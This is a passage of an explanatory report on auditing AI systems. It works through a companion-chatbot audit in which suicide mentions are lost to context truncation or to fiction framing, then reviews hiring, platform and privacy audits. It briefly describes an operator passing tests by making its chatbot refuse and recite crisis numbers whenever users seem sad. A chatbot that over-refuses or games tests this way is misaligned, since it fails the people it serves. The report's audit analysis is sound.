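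To estimate the reach, the auditor checks the conversation log, which shows about 1,500 real conversations of this kind a month. If the simulated teenagers are realistic, the chatbot fails in about 90 of them, though the true number could plausibly be from 45 to 155. The severity is high and the reach is medium.

The auditor then looks for the causes. In nine of the 12 failures, the operator's software, which drops old messages when a conversation gets long, was no longer sending the model the teenager's first message about dying. The auditor's engineer repeats each of these nine conversations ten times with the message restored and ten times without it. The chatbot fails in 2 of the 90 runs with the message and 58 of the 90 without it, so the missing message is very likely the main cause. In the other three failures, the teenager had said she was writing a story, and the chatbot treated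 everything afterwards as fiction. The operator had missed the more common fault because its release tests stopped at 20 turns.

The auditor tells the operator on 13 November 2028, before the rest of the audit is finished, because teenagers are at risk now. They agree on this plan:

| Correction | Owner | Deadline | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim protection: once a child mentions suicide, show the crisis line for the rest of the conversation and have a person read it within an hour, including at weekends | Head of user safety | 15 November 2028 | 100 test conversations, half of them at the weekend, all get both protections |
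| Find and help teenagers the fault has already affected | Clinical lead | 4 December 2028 | A second clinician rereads 100 conversations at random and finds no urgent case that the first reader missed |
| Keep a short note of any mention of suicide and send it to the model with every later message | Head of engineering | 15 January 2029 | 299 fresh long conversations without a failure |
| Stop a fictional setting from switching off the crisis response | Head of engineering | 15 January 2029 | 299 fresh story-writing conversations without a failure |
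| Add 80-turn conversations to the release tests, and block any version that fails | Head of product | 31 January 2029 | The auditor submits the old, faulty version, and the release tests reject it |
| Check that the repairs have lasted | Compliance officer | 30 April 2029 | The auditor repeats the tests on the current version and reads a fresh sample of real conversations |

The operator has no weekend reviewers yet, so it has to pay an outside crisis service to provide the interim protection. That protection stays until the permanent repairs are complete and the new release tests have passed.

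Finding the affected teenagers would also take a lot of work. Three months of logs would contain about 4,500 relevant conversations. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 750 hours, or two full weeks for about ten clinicians. They should read the newest conversations first, because the teenagers in them are the most likely to still be in danger. The operator should start hiring clinicians the day it gets the finding.

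The repair may itself count as a substantial modification under Adam's Law. If it does, the operator has to leave time in the schedule for a new risk assessment before release.

### Why the retest needs 299 clean runs

The auditor wants to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is now below 1 per cent. Suppose the true rate were exactly 1 per cent. Each run would then have a 99 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that *n* independent runs all passed would be 0.99^*n*. The auditor needs a number of runs for which that chance is no more than 5 per cent:

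0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

The test needs 299 runs. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5.004 per cent in 298 runs, just over the 5 per cent threshold, and 4.95 per cent in 299. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. A clean result in 200 conversations, the original number, would support only the conclusion that the rate is below 1.5 per cent.

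A single failure means the product hasn't passed. If the auditor wants to allow one failure, it has to plan for 473 runs from the beginning, or 628 to allow two. It can't run 299, see one failure and then add another 174 to reach 473, because a product with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If the operator makes ten repairs that leave the failure rate at 1 per cent, and asks for a full retest after each one, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one retest will show no failures. The auditor should therefore report every attempt and require a longer test after a failed one.

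A good repair can also fail the test. If the true rate had fallen to 0.5 per cent, the product would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. At 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 74 per cent. An operator that expects a rate just below the limit should ask for a larger test that allows some failures, because its product will probably fail the smaller one.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the graders notice every failure. Suppose the auditor used only 30 different teenagers, with ten runs each, and results for the same teenager had a correlation of 0.2. The 300 runs would carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, and a clean result would show only that the failure rate was below about 2.8 per cent. Writing 299 different histories would be better. If clinicians took half an hour to read each conversation, the reading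 would cost about $22,000, which is cheap compared with the rest of the audit.

The follow-up runs have to differ from the original 200, in case the operator has trained the chatbot on the failures in the audit report. The auditor should also repeat the original runs, but only to diagnose problems.

AAfailure rate of 1 per cent may still be too high. With 1,500 such conversations a month, a rate just below that would mean nearly 15 failures. To show that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need 2,995 clean runs. It could begin with 299 clean runs. The operator could then release a repair that is clearly better than the old version, and keep the hourly human review until the larger test is complete.

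### Disputes, missed deadlines and penalties

The operator may dispute the facts, the grade or the proposed repair. Factual disputes are usually the easiest to settle, because both sides can look at the same logs. If they disagree about the grade, an outside clinician or engineer whom both sides chose before the audit could decide within, say, ten working days. The interim protection should stay in place in the meantime, so that the operator can't gain time by objecting. Disputes about the repair should follow the Digital Services Act, which lets the operator choose a different measure if it explains why. The alternative measure should have to pass the same test of success.

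Some delays are reasonable, such as when an engineer discovers that the safety note slows every reply by four seconds. The operator should ask for an extension before the deadline passes, give its reasons and propose extra protection for the additional weeks. The auditor should record the original date next to the new one, so readers can see if a repair due in 30 days has taken a year.

If the operator misses a deadline without an extension, the matter should go to its board within days. The contract could also require the operator to tell the attorney general about any high-severity finding whose correction is more than 30 days overdue. Adam's Law doesn't require this, and without such a clause the auditor may have to keep the matter confidential.

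A penalty needs to exceed what the operator saves by delaying. If a weekend shift costs $20,000 a week, a penalty of $5,000 a week makes it cheaper to leave the shift empty. The money should go to somebody other than the auditor, who would otherwise profit from ruling that repairs are late. Courts may also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the loss. Automatically restricting the product is more dependable. For example, if the repair isn't ready by 15 January, the operator has to end children's conversations at 20 turns until it is ready, and hand anyone in crisis over to a person.

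A court order is stronger than any of these terms. The judge in the Meta case keeps the power to enforce and modify the judgment, so the states can return to the same court if Meta breaks its commitments. An auditor with only a contract can publish its findings if the contract allows, but it can't compel the operator to do anything.

### Repairs that cause new harm

A repair can make the chatbot worse in another way. The invented operator could pass all 299 runs by making its chatbot recite a crisis line's number and refuse to continue whenever anyone sounds sad. A girl who wanted to talk about failing a maths test might then stop confiding in it. That could be good for her if she talked to her aunt instead, or bad if she moved to a chatbot with no safeguards. Notifying parents can also put a child in danger if the parents are the cause of the child's distress.

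The auditor should therefore test for both kinds of error. Chapman and colleagues likewise advise companies to measure how often their age checks let children in and how often they wrongly turn adults away. For the crisis repair, the auditor could add 300 harmless conversations, such as one with a student writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, and set a limit on how many the chatbot may interrupt. If it interrupts 60 of them, or 20 per cent, the operator should revise the repair.

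Some side effects appear outside the conversation. Stricter age checks may require users to hand over identity documents, which thieves can steal. ComplexDiscovery cites Discord's October 2025 statement that a breach at a supplier might have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The supplier had used the photos to review age appeals. The Meta settlement reduces this risk by requiring Meta to delete most age-check data soon after determining a user's age status. The invented operator's corrective plan should similarly set a date for deleting its new safety notes, because they record some of the most private things a teenager could say.

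An incorrect safety note could itself cause trouble. A boy who quoted a song lyric about dying might get crisis messages for weeks. Clinicians should read a sample of the notes during the first month, and users should be able to correct them.

### When the company is sold

A corrective plan in an audit contract binds the operator that signed it. If another company buys only the chatbot and its data, the buyer might not take over that contract, and the repairs due in January might never be made. The buyer would still have to comply with Adam's Law if it offered the chatbot to children, but the Act doesn't require it to finish the previous owner's plan.

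Several states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide when the company went bankrupt in October 2026. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes a notice that 40 attorneys general filed in the case. The company had restricted what children could do on its service, but the states warned that these limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

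Six weeks later, 42 attorneys general opposed the planned sale, objecting that it had no safeguards for the people whose conversations were for sale. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the auction, set for 1 December, would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, along with personal data such as IP addresses. Over 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors. The number of children's accounts was probably higher, since a 15-year-old who registered as 19 would count as an adult.

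Meta's position is different because its commitments are in a court judgment that lasts ten years. According to ComplexDiscovery, the agreement's release of certain children's privacy claims also covers successors, so a company that took over Meta's business could benefit from it. It would be odd for a successor to receive that protection without the duties Meta accepted in exchange. A court can sometimes enforce an order against a successor, depending on the order and the type of sale, so a settlement should state that a buyer must finish the repairs and keep the auditor.

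The invented operator can do something similar by contract. It could promise to sell the chatbot only if the buyer accepts the corrective plan in writing, to give the auditor 30 days' notice of a sale, and to switch off children's access if the buyer refuses. Such promises are weakest in bankruptcy, where a court may let the company abandon a contract to pay its creditors. If a repair protects children from serious harm, the attorney general could ask a court to turn the plan into a court order while the operator is still solvent.

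## Judging whether audits have worked where they were required

A corrective plan helps only if the audit finds the problem and somebody acts on the finding. The records of three audit requirements show how this can go wrong: New York City's law on hiring software, the EU's yearly audits of large platforms, and the privacy assessments that the FTC ordered for Facebook in 2012. None of them is about companion chatbots, but chatbot auditors can learn from all three.

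### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tools. The law took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

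Most of the audit is one calculation. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selected, then divides it by the highest group's share. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under US regulators' rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

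*Null Compliance* reports on a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each website, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted a report, or about 5 per cent. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

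These counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law.

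Some employers probably had an audit and did not publish it. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense because the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a low impact ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market fall short of that level.

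### What the published hiring audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 audit firms. They found that 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is far higher than the earlier figure of nine in 386, but much of the difference could come from counting audits instead of ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have about a 38 per cent chance of containing at least one.

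About 16 per cent of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases a random-number generator produced the scores. Employers may also pool their data with that of other employers using the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the example above had another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption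 is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure was 28 per cent, which is still high for audits meant to measure this ratio.

One audit firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

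### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's review. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

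In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out these audits, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business. They also report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

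The department said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But if three-quarters of complaints never reach it, a shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Researchers had already listed the 32 companies it checked as having published audits, so the check could not detect what may be the most common violation, an employer failing to publish a required audit.

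Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but it also describes campaigns on pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions, which will take up some of the department's time. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

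Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City. That may or may not have helped applicants, since human recruiters can also be biased and don't have to publish an audit.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's platform audits are much broader, and large accounting firms carry out many of them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024, and compared how the auditors had checked three obligations. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

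| Obligation | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about changes during the year |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Stated that it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
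| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that a contract made the data's controller responsible for it | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

The checks on YouTube's recommendations did test the product, though the report doesn't say how much difference the options made. Several other checks would miss obvious failures. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 when joining Instagram would count as an adult both on the platform and in the audit. Blocking the word "diabetes" in TikTok's adverts would not stop an advertiser from reaching people who watch videos about insulin.

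KPMG declined to give an opinion on TikTok's protection of minors because the European Commission was already investigating it. An auditor may have good reason not to prejudge an open case, but readers therefore learned least about a subject that already worried the regulator, and KPMG did not examine how TikTok determines users' ages.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that its evidence was limited. The other services received positive conclusions on questions about as hard to verify. If this pattern is general, auditors who are frank about the limits of their evidence make their clients look worse than auditors who aren't. Four reports by two firms can't establish that, since KPMG may just be more cautious than EY. Counting overall opinions wouldn't settle it either, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

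Auditors can also be misled when they rely on what a platform says about itself. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations that TikTok gives users for its recommendations. For 34 per cent of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who used these explanations to check the recommendation system would have relied on false information.

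The researchers concluded that the auditors' methods, which come from financial auditing, suit systems that change little between inspections. They recommend adding tests that use simulated users to show how the platform behaves. Their own expertise is partly in such testing. They saw only the public reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. The researchers also didn't study the companies' replies to the auditors' recommendations. The four reports therefore provide good evidence about how the auditors worked, but none about whether the platforms became safer.

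### Facebook's privacy assessments

The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy practices every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' information.

By then, Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign, had improperly obtained users' data, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. The data came from an outside developer's app and covered 87 million people. The public could read the assessment only after the scandal, when the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request. EPIC's *FOIA Cases*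 places the data collection between 2014 and 2016, within the period the assessments covered.

PwC tested controls that Facebook had largely defined itself. In a confidential letter that later became public, Facebook (2018) described its privacy programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC's opinion was "based upon" the programme as Facebook's management had set it out. All 61 controls could have worked as described even if an important risk had no adequate control. The invented operator could leave such a gap by listing 61 controls over its own staff and none over the outside companies that receive its conversation logs.

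It isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. If it didn't, PwC relied too much on the company to volunteer bad news. PwC's favourable conclusion is even harder to defend if it knew. The data had already left Facebook, so an assessor could have asked for every known case in which an outside developer had misused data, then visited a sample of developers to see what data they held. This would have been more intrusive than testing Facebook's internal controls.

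In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a much stricter order. The assessor must now do its own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and can't rely primarily on what management says. Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The FTC must approve the assessor and can remove it. The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. The programme also covers Instagram and WhatsApp.

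In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order, and Meta disputed the accusation. The FTC pointed out that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. This is some evidence that the stricter terms led to more critical assessments, although a single company's history can't show which changes mattered.

### Where the requirements broke down

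Vague criteria caused trouble in all three places. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York's rules don't settle whether an audit should cover the hiring tool alone or the whole decision it feeds into. Precise criteria help but aren't enough. New York defined the impact ratio so that it could never exceed one, yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above one in 54 per cent of audits. Adam's Law uses terms such as "reasonable measures" and "disproportionate" praise, which leave much more room for disagreement.

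Letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them may be the most serious of these mistakes, because it lets them avoid the audit altogether. *Null Compliance* recommends defining coverage by a system's purpose. Any software that scores or ranks applicants would then need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer claimed to give it. Adam's Law does this fairly well for the first audit, since an operator that admits children can't easily deny doing so, but badly for updates, which the operator assesses itself.

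New York has no central collection of audits, which makes the reports hard to find and so less likely to be read. The Cornell students often clicked through 17 to 19 pages without finding one. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. If employers had to file their reports in one public place and leave the old ones there, anyone could see whose audit was overdue.

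The effects of these weaknesses multiply. Suppose a law reaches half the companies it should, auditors find 60 per cent of the serious problems at those companies, and a regulator reads half of the findings and gets half of those problems fixed. Only 7.5 per cent of serious problems would be fixed (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). Perfect auditors would raise that to 12.5 per cent. If the auditors stayed the same but the law reached every company and the regulator read every finding, it would rise to 30 per cent.

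### Early tests of a new assurance method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to design a better audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a prototype that covers a system from the first idea to its use after release. The assessor identifies who was responsible for each stage, interviews them from a prepared list of questions, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each part of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and the outcome. The steps above the current grade show the company what to improve. One of the four possible overall grades is that the assessor didn't get enough access, so a company that refuses the necessary access can't still receive a favourable grade.

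The researchers tried the method on two real systems. One was a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people involved with it. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions of the method.

The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the software would have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The people meant to use it hadn't been properly consulted, and it was never deployed. An end user of the housing tool had no way to get the concrete information they wanted about its effects on people who needed housing. Catching such problems before development starts would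 be cheaper than auditing the finished product.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tested their own method, revised it as they went, and didn't compare it with any other. They didn't collect data on how the systems performed in the two trials, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. They interviewed nobody who needed housing, and didn't follow up to see whether either organisation improved. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that paid for part of the work.

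One of the experts also couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for outside assurance. Another thought the method suited general-purpose AI less well, which matters for chatbots. Participants also worried about the time and money required.

### Do the objections to audits hold up?

Businesses often object to the cost. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told New York's city council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a set of AI bills could impose large burdens "without commensurate benefits for consumers". His testimony was about AI rules in general, but it is fair to ask whether the benefits of audits justify their burdens. None of the three records shows that they do, because nobody measured the benefits. In the Gujarat experiment, where the benefits were measured, they were estimated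 at several times the costs once auditors no longer depended on the plants they inspected. Cost is therefore a good argument against weak audits, which waste whatever a company pays for them, but a poorer one against strict audits, though small companies may still need an exemption or a subsidy.

The records largely support the complaint that audits become box-ticking. An employer could satisfy New York's law with a table of ratios based on invented applicants, and PwC approved a programme of 61 controls while the company it was auditing knew about a large-scale misuse of data. But box-ticking is much harder when a second team will repeat the measurement, or when the auditor has to talk to the product as a teenager would.

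False reassurance is a more serious worry, because a bad audit that people trust can be worse than none. One vendor of hiring software wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but didn't publish how many applicants were in each group. No one knows how often such claims mislead people. Still, a parent who reads that a chatbot "passed an independent audit" could easily conclude that it is safe for a lonely 14-year-old, even if the auditor checked only the time limits. Whenever operators advertise an audit result, they should have to quote the auditor's own statement of what it did and didn't test.

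Companies also fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or users' data. The studies of these three records report no leaks by auditors, but none of them looked for leaks. New York's employers seem to have had more to fear from publishing their own results, since applicants could use a low ratio in court. *Null Compliance* suggests that legal protection for employers that publish might lead to more public audits. Such protection would also make it harder for victims to prove discrimination, so it should be narrow, perhaps covering only problems that the company promptly fixes.

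Qualified auditors are scarce, but a legal requirement can create demand for them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that European and British rules are laying the foundations for an auditing industry, and at least 11 firms were doing audits under New York's law within 16 months. The quality of their reports shows that having more firms does not necessarily lead to better audits. Regulators need expertise too. According to the Comptroller, New York's department did not consult the city's own technology office about the 32 audits it reviewed, although it could have.

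### A checklist for reading a published audit

A reader can get through these questions in about an hour. If the report doesn't answer the fourth, its conclusions aren't worth much.

- Which product, version and dates does the audit cover, and what does it leave out?
- Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else does the auditor sell to the company?
- Are the criteria precise enough for two auditors to reach the same answer, or did the company write its own?
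- For each conclusion, what did the auditor test for itself, and what did it accept from the company?
- Does the evidence come from this company's real users, and how much of it is missing?
- Did the auditor ask for every serious incident the company knew about during the period?
- What did the company refuse to provide, and which conclusions does that affect?
- If the auditor found nothing wrong, were its tests large and hard enough to find a problem?
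- Who has to repair each problem, by what date, and who will retest it?
- Can you still read last year's report, and has a regulator read the full text of this one?
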